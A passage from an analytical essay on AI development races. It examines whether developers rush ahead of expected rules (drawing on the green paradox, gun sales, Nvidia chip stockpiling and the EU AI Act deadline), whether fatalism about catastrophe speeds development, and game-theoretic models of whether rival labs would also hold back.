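This study was observational, and places with many woodpeckers may differ in ways the surveys did not record. The effect of colonies within five miles was not statistically significant, although some of those plots may already have been under restrictions. In a separate study of the same bird, *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more likely to cut.

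The effect seems to have faded later. In an unpublished 2004 draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael found little sign of early felling in the 1990s. Owners may have had less reason to hurry because the rules had become milder. In 1992 officials drafted guidance that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect for each woodpecker colony, and in 1995 they began promising no further restrictions to owners who protected an agreed number of the birds.

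The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a similar effect in energy markets, called the green paradox. If oil producers expect a law to limit future sales, they sell more now, which lowers the price and encourages people to burn more. A law meant to limit warming could therefore increase emissions before it takes effect.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested this with the Waxman-Markey bill, a proposed American limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Using bets placed in 2009 and 2010 on whether the bill would become law, they compared daily changes in the odds with changes in the price of oil futures. The price fell when the bill became more likely to pass. Cheaper oil could instead have improved the bill's chances, but the effect was larger on days when the odds moved sharply, mostly because of committee meetings that Congress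 had scheduled in advance. The bill failed, but they estimate that its passage would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 percent.

Evidence from coal is more mixed. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) found that the price of coal for later delivery rose when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in April 2010, and estimated that the effort may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. But Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened in the same week, which makes the price rise harder to interpret. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) found that coal prices fell after the US government announced a programme to reduce acid rain, but that market conditions and other rules kept power plants from switching to dirtier coal.

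Researchers observed such a rush before a fishing ban. On 1 January 2015, the Pacific nation of Kiribati closed a protected area about the size of California to commercial fishing. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) used satellite data to compare fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other islands. Fishing in both places followed the same trend until September 2013, when people began searching online for news of a possible closure. Fishing in the area then rose 130 percent above the level the researchers would otherwise have expected. The extra fishing equalled the amount the ban would prevent in a year and a half.

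Such studies depend heavily on the comparison area. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* examined an apparent rush of tuna boats into a marine reserve off the north-eastern United States before it closed to most fishing. It found just as much activity outside the boundary, because fishing was good throughout the area that autumn. A cluster of AI releases before a deadline could likewise have an unrelated cause.

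AI also differs from oil in that hurrying could have larger consequences. Selling oil early leaves a producer with less to sell later, but a company that finishes a model early still has it and may use it to build the next one.

### Gun sales after mass shootings

American gun sales come closer to the AI case, because a shocking event prompts demands for a rule. Americans bought about 3 million more guns than usual after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012 and about 1.7 million more after the San Bernardino attack in December 2015. The economists Levine and McKnight (2017) found no surge after the 2017 shootings in Las Vegas and Sutherland Springs, although the Las Vegas shooting was the deadliest in modern American history. Their figures, in EconoFact's *Catch-22?*, come from FBI background checks.

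Within days of the Sandy Hook shooting, President Obama set up a task force on gun violence, and in January he proposed new controls. Gun sales passed 600,000 in the four days starting with the task force's announcement. They remained high until the Senate rejected the controls in April. Fear of violence alone would not explain why sales fell after the vote, or why other notorious shootings had so little effect on sales.

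But only two mass shootings produced large surges in gun sales, and one of them, San Bernardino, was also a terrorist attack, which may have led people to buy guns for protection. Buying a gun in a hurry is also much easier than training a model in a hurry. A developer can rush only the steps it is nearly ready to take, such as releasing a finished model or ordering more chips.

### Chips and export controls

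Chinese technology companies hurried to buy Nvidia's H20 chip before the United States could restrict it. Nvidia, an American company, had designed the H20 to be weak enough to comply with existing restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 for possible restrictions on the H20 too. They asked Nvidia for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. The orders were worth more than $12 billion, and Nvidia shipped several billion dollars' worth before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports orders of at least $16 billion in the first three months of the year.

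The companies were also responding to demand. DeepSeek's new models had become popular early that year, and Fortune (2025) attributed the surge in orders to demand for them. That explains why the companies wanted more computing power better than it explains why they wanted a year's supply at once. One Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that every major technology company in the country had been stockpiling because the industry expected the restriction.

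Stockpiling met both conditions for successful pre-emption, because the buyers could order chips before the rule arrived and the United States couldn't easily take back chips already in Chinese data centres. But the restriction was an export control, which one government used against a rival's industry. The case shows that AI companies will spend billions to get ahead of a rule, but not that a public warning about AI safety led them to do so.

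### Europe's deadline for existing models

The European Union's AI Act offers a better test, because it sets safety duties and favours models released before a fixed date. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and include those behind popular chatbots. Duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025). Under *Article 111* of the Act, the developer of a model on the market by then has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore had two more years to comply than one that released a model on 3 August.

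The newsletter VasuGPT speculated that summer that Google and OpenAI were trying to release everything they could before the deadline, and predicted that OpenAI would launch GPT-5 in time. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the deadline, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, three days after it. Companies that highly valued the extra two years would probably have tried harder to release these models a week sooner. But there seems to be no systematic comparison of release dates around the deadline, so other developers may have hurried.

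There also does not seem to be a documented case of a developer moving up a training run or release to finish before a safety rule took effect. Such a case would be hard to detect, because companies decide their schedules in private and have little reason to admit avoiding a rule.

The exemption may not have been worth a rush. Frontier developers replace their models so often that a model from July 2025 would be old by August 2027, and Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* notes that models and modified versions released after the cutoff do not qualify. Companies that expected little trouble from breaking the rules would also have had little reason to hurry. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover began only in August 2026. Even then, some developers seem not to have complied. A few days after enforcement began,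 AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 of the required public summaries of training data and estimated that about 20 were missing.

High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, may later provide a stronger test of whether developers rush releases. These systems can stay exempt from the Act indefinitely if they are on the market before its rules for them apply, unless their design then changes significantly or public authorities use them. For recruitment software, those rules are now due to apply in December 2027. Developers of these systems have more reason to release early because the exemption can be permanent rather than limited to two years.

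### Waiting, lobbying and moving

An expected rule can also slow a developer down. Suppose a company is considering a data centre that costs 100. It will be worth 150 if no rule arrives and 60 if one does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now yields an expected profit of 5. If the company waits to find out whether the rule will arrive, it builds only if there is no rule and expects a profit of 25, minus any income lost by waiting. It should therefore wait unless the delay costs more than 20.

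But if any data centre that exists before the rule is exempt, it will be worth 150 either way. Building now then yields 50, so the company should hurry. Uncertainty about the law therefore encourages companies to delay if the law will apply to existing investments, and to hurry if it will not. Norman and Schlenker note that studies of other environmental policies have found effects in both directions.

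Existing rules can also delay releases. According to Techzine's *The EU AI Act gets serious on August 2*, European law, including the data-protection regulation, has prevented some new models from launching in Europe at the same time as in North America. Such a delay doesn't necessarily slow the models' development.

A developer can also try to make a strict rule less likely. In the earlier example, lobbying that cuts the monthly chance of a strict rule from 5 to 2 percent lowers the chance that one arrives before a release in 12 months from 46 to 22 percent. That reduces the risk slightly more than releasing six months early would, and the company keeps its original schedule. Supporting a mild rule may have the same effect if it satisfies people who would otherwise demand a stricter one. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code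 of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. The four companies may have signed to prevent tougher rules, because they agreed with the code, or because it was a convenient way to comply.

Companies can also move the work abroad. Nikkei Asia reports that Chinese companies looked for ways to buy Nvidia chips outside China and considered setting up foreign subsidiaries. A company could combine moving with lobbying or hurrying by arguing for a later effective date and using the extra months to prepare a site abroad or finish a model.

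### Designing rules that nobody gains by beating

Rules that take effect sooner leave companies less time to rush ahead of them. In October 2023 the American government told Nvidia that new restrictions on chip sales to China applied immediately. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others had placed orders worth more than $5 billion for 2024, according to Fortune (2023). The immediate start blocked deliveries that a later date would have allowed.

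A rule can prompt a rush within a day and still reduce the activity in the long run. In July 2016 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced stricter enforcement of the state's ban on assault weapons. Dealers sold 2,549 rifles that day, up from 132 the day before, according to CommonWealth Beacon. Balakrishna and Wilbur (2022), in *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?*, give a lower figure of 1,349 extra assault rifles within five days, still a 560 percent increase. They also found that sales in 2017 were about two-thirds lower than in comparable earlier periods.

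McDermott, the fishing study's lead author, says in the University of Oregon's *Plans for marine reserves can spark overfishing, study finds* that a shorter gap between announcement and enforcement might help, but that winning the support of those affected takes time. AI regulators also need time to consult people who understand the systems, and developers need time to build tests and keep records. Governments could take their time over the details but set an early cut-off date. When the British government announced in July 2024 that private school fees would carry value-added tax from January, it also taxed fees that parents paid in advance after the announcement. An AI law could similarly cover every model released after the bill first appeared, even if the bill took a year to pass.

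A temporary halt can serve the same purpose while a government decides. RTÉ reported that Beijing asked some Chinese companies in January 2026 to stop ordering the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, partly to discourage them from stockpiling it before the government settled its policy.

Regulators can also shorten or remove the exemption for existing systems. A newer clause of Article 111 covers systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August 2026. It gives their providers only four months to meet a transparency duty, compared with two years for general-purpose models. Some allowance for old systems is reasonable because, as Simmons & Simmons point out, compliance takes considerable time and effort. But legislators can give developers longer to complete paperwork while applying safety duties to every model still in use, without punishing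 companies for having released a model earlier.

A rule that applies once a model is released gives developers a reason to release models before it takes effect, and a rule that covers only new training runs gives them a reason to start runs early. The 60-to-90-day limit on training successors that Amodei asked Congress for could encourage early starts if it exempted runs already under way. If it covered those runs too, starting early would gain developers nothing and could leave expensive chips idle, but regulators would need to know which runs were in progress.

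None of these measures helps if the legislature debates a rule and then rejects it. Months of debate after the Sandy Hook shooting led to millions of extra gun sales but no new federal controls, and EconoFact concludes that failed attempts at gun control may do more harm than good. Legislators who expect a long fight over AI can reduce the risk by passing a narrow rule that covers models in development before debating the rest.

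## Speeding up because disaster seems unavoidable

People who work on AI often say that it will arrive whatever they do. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, told The New York Times in 2023 that part of him regretted his work, but that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Someone can believe that AI is inevitable and still expect it to turn out well, or race to keep a less careful rival from winning.

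A fatalist about AI believes that catastrophe will come whatever they do, so their own restraint cannot change the outcome. They have no reason to think that a careful winner would save anyone, but they may also see little point in holding back.

### Why bad news can reduce caution

The economist Michael Kremer analysed this kind of reasoning in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS* (1996). He argued that a higher risk of HIV gives people with little sexual activity a reason to cut back, but may make very active people fatalistic. They may then cut back only slightly, or even take more risks.

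This happens because nobody can catch HIV twice. If each exposure has a chance x of causing infection, one more exposure after n earlier ones adds x(1−x)ⁿ to the total chance of infection. Suppose the estimate of x rises from 10 to 50 percent. For someone with one earlier exposure, the added risk rises from 9 to 25 percentage points, so the news encourages caution. For someone with nine earlier exposures, it falls from 3.9 points to 0.1, because that person is almost certainly infected already.

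Kremer also argued that if less active people cut back by a larger proportion than others, the remaining pool of partners becomes more dangerous for everyone still in it. Something similar could happen in AI if a warning persuaded only the careful developers to stop.

### The risk that one more project adds

The same reasoning applies to AI if several projects could each independently cause the same catastrophe. Suppose one project has a 5 percent chance of causing it. If the other projects together have a 10 percent chance, this project adds 4.5 percentage points to the total risk. If they have a 90 percent chance, it adds only 0.5 points, because in most cases the catastrophe would have happened anyway. In general, a project with risk p adds p(1−B), where B is the combined risk from all the other projects.

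The table's last column shows the effect of a shared remedy, such as a safety technique that every other developer adopts and that cuts B by a tenth.

| Background risk (B) | Points added by a project with a 5% risk | Points removed by the shared remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 8.55 |

As the background risk rises, a developer has less reason to be careful with its own project but more reason to work on a remedy that others will use. Despair therefore discourages all safety work only if people think no such remedy exists or that they can't help produce it.

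A developer with less reason for care still needs a reason to hurry. Suppose the project brings an immediate gain of 10, perhaps in salaries and fame, and a catastrophe would cause harm of 900. When B, the chance of catastrophe without the project, is 10 percent, the project adds an expected harm of 40.5, so the developer holds back. When B is 90 percent, the added harm is 4.5, so the developer builds. The gain exceeds the added harm once B passes about 78 percent.

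A prize that comes only if the world survives doesn't have this effect. In the earlier game with W = 100, D = 900 and a 20 percent chance of disaster, a side that built alone had an expected loss of 100. If other projects already carry a 90 percent risk of disaster, that loss shrinks to 10. It never becomes a gain, because the catastrophe that would make restraint pointless would also destroy the prize. People who want the money or excitement now can therefore be tempted to build out of fatalism, but fatalism alone gives no reason to race for lasting dominance.

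The comparison with HIV also has limits. According to Kerwin's *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (2018), this kind of fatalism arises only when people see a harm as all-or-nothing and irreversible, and either can't easily check whether they already have it or can't entirely avoid future exposure. Human extinction is all-or-nothing and irreversible, and other developers' projects could be the exposure that a developer can't avoid. But a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic can happen more than once, so another reckless project can still make things worse. Even someone who considers extinction certain has a reason to delay it, since a year's delay would give everyone alive another year.

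### Experiments on HIV and COVID-19

Kerwin tested the theory in southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. He randomly assigned 1,292 people to a control group or to a group that learned the true risk from unprotected sex with an infected partner, about 0.1 percent per act. At the end of the study, the informed group estimated this risk at 33 percent on average, compared with 74 percent in the control group.

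Most people took more risks when they thought sex was safer. Kerwin estimated that a 10 percent rise in perceived risk would reduce risky sex by about 6 percent on average. But the people who had initially thought the risk was highest became more careful after learning that it was smaller. For those with the very highest initial beliefs about the risk, he estimated that a 10 percent rise in perceived risk would increase risky sex by 29 percent.

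People with very high initial estimates also became less likely to think they already had HIV, as the theory predicts. But the experiment found fatalism only among people with extreme beliefs, and most people who thought they might be infected did not respond fatalistically.

*Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) found a more general effect in an online experiment with 3,610 residents of the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers showed one group the upper end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was, another group the lower end, and a control group neither. Random assignment let them use the resulting differences in belief to estimate how beliefs about infectiousness affected willingness to take precautions.

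Participants greatly overestimated how infectious the virus was, and seeing the experts' figures partly corrected their estimates. The more infectious people thought the virus was, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others. Akesson and colleagues call this the fatalism effect.

The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did. It ran from 26 to 29 March 2020, when the disease was new and official advice was changing quickly. The registry entry, *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19* (Akesson, 2020), has a citation date of 27 April, so it isn't evidence that the researchers predicted the result before collecting the data. Some participants may also have doubted that keeping their distance would work against such an infectious virus, and doubt about a remedy can discourage people even when the background risk is low.

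*Fatalism in the context of COVID-19* (Jimenez, Restar and colleagues, 2020) found that people who saw the virus as a death sentence were more reluctant to take recommended precautions. But this is a correlation, and people who already disliked the precautions may have adopted a fatalistic view to justify themselves.

### Frightening messages and remedies

Fear appeals are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experimental results from 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect.

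Many theorists expected fear to backfire if a message didn't assure people that they could act, or that acting would help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without this assurance were less effective but did not backfire, and identified no circumstances in which fear appeals made people behave worse.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what the assurance should contain, using 158 comparisons. The average effect was 0.35 when the message said that the recommended action worked and 0.18 when it didn't mention this. Telling people that they could take the action made no clear difference. Messages that cast doubt on whether the action worked still had a positive effect of 0.23, but only 17 comparisons tested this, and the doubt could be mild, for example that HIV infection is possible even with a condom.

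An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear combined with little confidence in a remedy produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject. Someone who avoids thinking about a danger may stop taking precautions, but has no particular reason to work faster.

It is hard to say how far this research applies to AI developers. About 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health, and many asked for something simple, such as getting vaccinated. People who intend to act also may not do so. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, but only one measured behaviour, and it found no difference in vaccine uptake. In the few comparisons on environmental or social topics, where one person's action usually achieves little, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect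 of only 0.06. A developer deciding whether to pause alone is probably closer to that situation than to a patient deciding whether to get vaccinated.

### Danger and impatience

Fear of extinction could also make people less willing to invest in the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Paradox of Doom* that people discount benefits they may not live to enjoy. People who care about their descendants discount less for the risk of their own death, since their children may enjoy the benefits instead. Extinction would leave no descendants, so caring about them does not reduce the discount for that risk.

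In the simplest version with altruism, the population is constant and humanity has a chance M of dying out each year. A benefit t years away is worth (1−M)ᵗ times as much as the same benefit today. If M is 0.1 percent, a benefit of 100 in 20 years is worth 98 now. If M is 5 percent, it is worth 36, so people would no longer spend 50 to get it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

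They allow one exception. People who believe a particular measure would lower the risk can approve it and become more patient at the same time. This exception is large, because anyone who pays for a measure against extinction presumably expects it to help.

The result also depends on the danger continuing from year to year. With a constant annual risk, removing one year's danger adds one year to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 1 or 5 percent. But if AI poses a one-time danger followed by 1,000 safe years, prevention becomes more valuable as the danger grows. Removing the danger then gains 50 expected years if the risk is 5 percent and 500 if it is 50 percent.

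An earlier paper by the same economists, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), includes a version of its model in which the long-run risk of extinction seems almost negligible. A benevolent planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption for safety, particularly if the planner discounted the future only slightly.

Impatience doesn't necessarily speed up a race. It makes long safety programmes less attractive, but also AI projects that will take ten years to bring returns. A company that wants returns sooner might release a finished model early but spend less on the next one.

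Tan treats this impatience as separate from the cancellation effect, which doesn't depend on how patient competitors are. Tan also describes the AI race as a "fatalistic equilibrium", but the developers in that model still believe that their actions matter. They race because being first gives them a slim chance of a good outcome.

### What developers have said

Some AI leaders have sounded fatalistic. In 2015, a few months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may well have been joking, but a great company is a reward that a developer can enjoy before a catastrophe.

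Musk made a similar remark when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. He said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, and would at least like to be alive to see it. Satisfying this kind of curiosity is also an immediate reward. But Musk expected a good outcome, so the remark doesn't show that he thought disaster was unavoidable. He had also founded xAI two years before he made it.

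Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people shouldn't resist. But he doesn't regard this as a catastrophe. In the terms of the race models, he treats the outcome as a small loss, so his reason for continuing differs from that of people who think disaster is unavoidable.

People who think catastrophe is very likely have often tried to reduce the risk rather than race. Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. He quit his research job at OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and campaigned for more openness about the risks. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity would almost certainly not survive, but urged people to keep improving its odds. He proposed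 counting each doubling of the odds of survival as equal progress, so raising the chance from 1 to 2 percent would count about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent.

These cases show why fatalism may lead to resignation or renewed effort instead of speeding up development. An engineer who expects the world to end could quit to spend more time with his family. Another might stay for the salary but stop arguing for expensive safety tests, which would make the race more dangerous and perhaps faster. A fatalist would work harder on building AI only if he also wanted what the work offers in the meantime.

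No survey of AI researchers or company staff appears to have included a question on whether believing disaster is unavoidable makes them work faster. Surveys have measured how likely respondents think disaster is, not whether they think it can be avoided. A researcher could put the probability at 20 percent because developers are being careless, and believe it would fall to 2 percent if they all took more care.

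### Whether the stated probabilities are high enough

Experts usually give probabilities of disaster far below the level at which one more project would add almost no danger. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers, who puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent, and Amodei, who puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

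If the background risk is 25 percent, a project with a 5 percent risk still adds 3.75 percentage points to the total risk, so someone who reasoned this way would keep three-quarters of the usual motive for restraint. A frontier developer's background risk should also be lower than the total risk it states, because that total includes the danger from its own systems. In the example with an immediate gain of 10 and a loss of 900 from catastrophe, even a background risk of 70 percent, Kokotajlo's figure, would not make building worthwhile.

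A developer that was already close to building could switch at a lower background risk. If the immediate gain were 30 instead of 10, it would switch at 33 percent. Fatalism could therefore change a few decisions at the upper end of the usual risk estimates, but it is unlikely to explain why the main competitors are racing.

This reaction could matter more if future warnings convinced people that catastrophe was more than 80 or 90 percent likely and that nothing could reduce the risk. Calls for a coordinated slowdown are less likely to provoke it, because they also propose a way to reduce the risk. But a developer that doubts its rivals would take part may not think a slowdown can work.

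## Whether a rival would also hold back

Tan finds that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does nothing to stop equally safe developers from racing. Abraham and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues, find that it can make restraint stable. They disagree mainly because they assume different things about what happens when a developer waits. Tan compares only leading with following, so if one developer waits, its rival deploys. The other two models also include the case where both wait.

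Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not yet decided whether to race. In Tan's model, the race has already started, and the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". But competitors can also stop after a race has started, so it is still unclear how likely a rival is to do so.

### Adding the rival's choice to Tan's model

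Let q be the chance that the rival also waits if the developer does, and count continued waiting by both as worth zero. If the loser gets nothing (S = 0), Tan's payoffs give this advantage of deploying over waiting:

π_selfV − I + D[(1−q)(1−π_rival) − (1−π_self)]

Tan does not make this calculation, but it reduces to Tan's formula with the saviour premium when q = 0. When q = 1, the rival is certain to wait, as in Tan's nuclear standoff.

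The bracket compares the chance of disaster if the developer deploys and its own system fails with the chance of disaster if it waits and the rival deploys a system that fails. A worse disaster strengthens the motive to deploy if the developer's own chance of failure is smaller than (1−q) times the rival's, and weakens that motive if the developer's chance is larger.

Suppose the developer puts its own chance of failure at 10 percent and its rival's at 20 percent. The turning point is q = 0.5, because half of 20 percent is 10 percent. The table shows the advantage of deploying when V = 100 and I = 10. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

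| Chance that the rival waits (q) | D = 500 | D = 1,000 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 180 | 280 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 140 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0 | −80 |
| 1 | 30 | −20 | −120 |

A developer that expects its rival to go ahead regardless thinks it can make disaster less likely by deploying first, so alarming news gives it more reason to deploy. If it expects the rival to wait, its own system is the main danger, and the same news gives it more reason to wait. When the developer puts the probability that its rival will wait, q, below 0.5, no disaster is bad enough to make it wait. Above 0.5, a sufficiently bad disaster will, but q must be higher if the disaster is less severe. If the disaster's severity, D, is 1,000, the developer waits only if q is above 0.9, and if D is 2,000, only if q is above 0.7.

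If the developer thinks both systems are equally safe, the turning point is q = 0. Tan's cancellation effect then holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. If there is any chance that the rival will wait, the prospect of a worse disaster discourages deployment, though perhaps only weakly. If both systems have a 10 percent chance of failure and q = 0.1, raising D from 500 to 1,000 lowers the advantage of deploying only from 75 to 70.

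A public warning may change q and D together. In the example of the unequal systems, if q is 0.4 and D is 500 before the warning, the advantage of deploying is 90. If the warning doubles D and leaves q the same, the advantage rises to 100. If q also rises to 0.6 because the rival looks frightened, the advantage falls to 60. If q instead falls to 0.2 because the rival looks likely to rush, the advantage rises to 140. In this example, news about the rival changes the advantage more than news about the disaster does.

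Assigning mutual waiting a value of zero is a simplification. Two developers that keep earning money from their existing systems would find waiting more attractive, but this doesn't move the turning point. If they expect to run the same race a year later, however, waiting only postpones some of the danger, so the prospect of a worse disaster deters them less.

### When the danger is neither low nor high

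*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, and each firm's restraint can depend on the other's. Both can speed up or slow down at any time, and each sees the other's progress. Safety improves at a fixed rate, g, and the maximum rate of development is 1. Whenever the leading firm's development is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

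A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The hazard is a rate that summarises how dangerous an endless race would be. If it is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms race. If it is above (1−g)α, keeping level with safety is stable and endless racing is not. Between these limits both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

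With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival will always race, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader does better by slowing. The middle range is (1−g)β wide, so expectations matter over a wider range of hazards when each firm's progress does more harm to the other.

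These firms care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster. When it is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Two firms that both want to stop can therefore still race to disaster because neither is sure enough that the other will stop.

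### What happens when one developer slows down

A developer might raise q by slowing down first. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, gives some support to this. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, and all of them may then be better off. The likely reason is that a slower rival puts less pressure on the others to cut safety.

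UChicago Harris also reports that a government project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more careful. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that commitments can improve welfare "in some environments". The commitment must also be convincing, and a company that merely announces a slower pace could reverse that decision the next month.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them. Gan models a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys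 the value of all three.

When the laboratories race, each uses half its computing power for capability research. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, a running total in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers this total by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. About nine-tenths of the racing laboratory's figure comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest from ordinary impatience and from counting only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

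If one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule and stays there, the other two cut theirs much less, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

The number of competitors affects whether rivals slow down. When all N laboratories are level and one slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is more than N(N−2) times what each laboratory would keep without winning. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two laboratories any prize is large enough, but with three the prize must be more than 3 times what each would keep, and with five more than 15 times.

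A laboratory that drops back improves every other laboratory's chance of winning. A rival that already expects most of its value to come from the prize then gains proportionally less from improving its chances further. But if most of a rival's value is secure without the prize and its chance of winning was small, its better odds make extra speed more rewarding. Models with only two competitors may therefore overstate how readily restraint would spread in an industry with several.

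The models also differ in whether competitors can respond to each other. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a fixed share of computing power, so none can threaten to speed up if another breaks a promise. A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule fails because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms watch each other, and the threat of resumed racing can keep both at a safe pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead get cooperation by letting a firm bind itself in advance.

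Gan's ranking of the outcomes is more credible than the number of months. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The 69-month figure also requires the laboratories to use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, which would nearly halt it. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

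### Promises and a treaty without inspections

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

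The two men were describing what they would do if q were 1, so their answers are weak evidence of its true value. Their answers could still raise q if each now believes the other, but they did not commit either company to anything. The remarks by Xu and Gao in September gave American developers little reason to expect restraint from China. Actions might raise q more than statements do, since the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment seemed to respond to each other's choices.

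The history of biological weapons shows how badly one side can misjudge the other. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

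The Soviet programme then grew. Around 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and only in 1992 did President Boris Yeltsin acknowledge that the military had been responsible.

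Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon had ended the American programme and thought the Americans were hiding it. He changed his mind only after he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had stopped, but without inspections it couldn't prove this to the people whose behaviour it hoped to influence.

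American restraint may not have caused the Soviet expansion, since Soviet scientists had also persuaded their leaders that new genetic techniques could produce better weapons. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that biological attacks have been relatively rare despite the treaty's weakness, and says one explanation is that the weapons might infect the user. If so, a shared danger discouraged attacks but didn't stop the Soviet Union from making the weapons.

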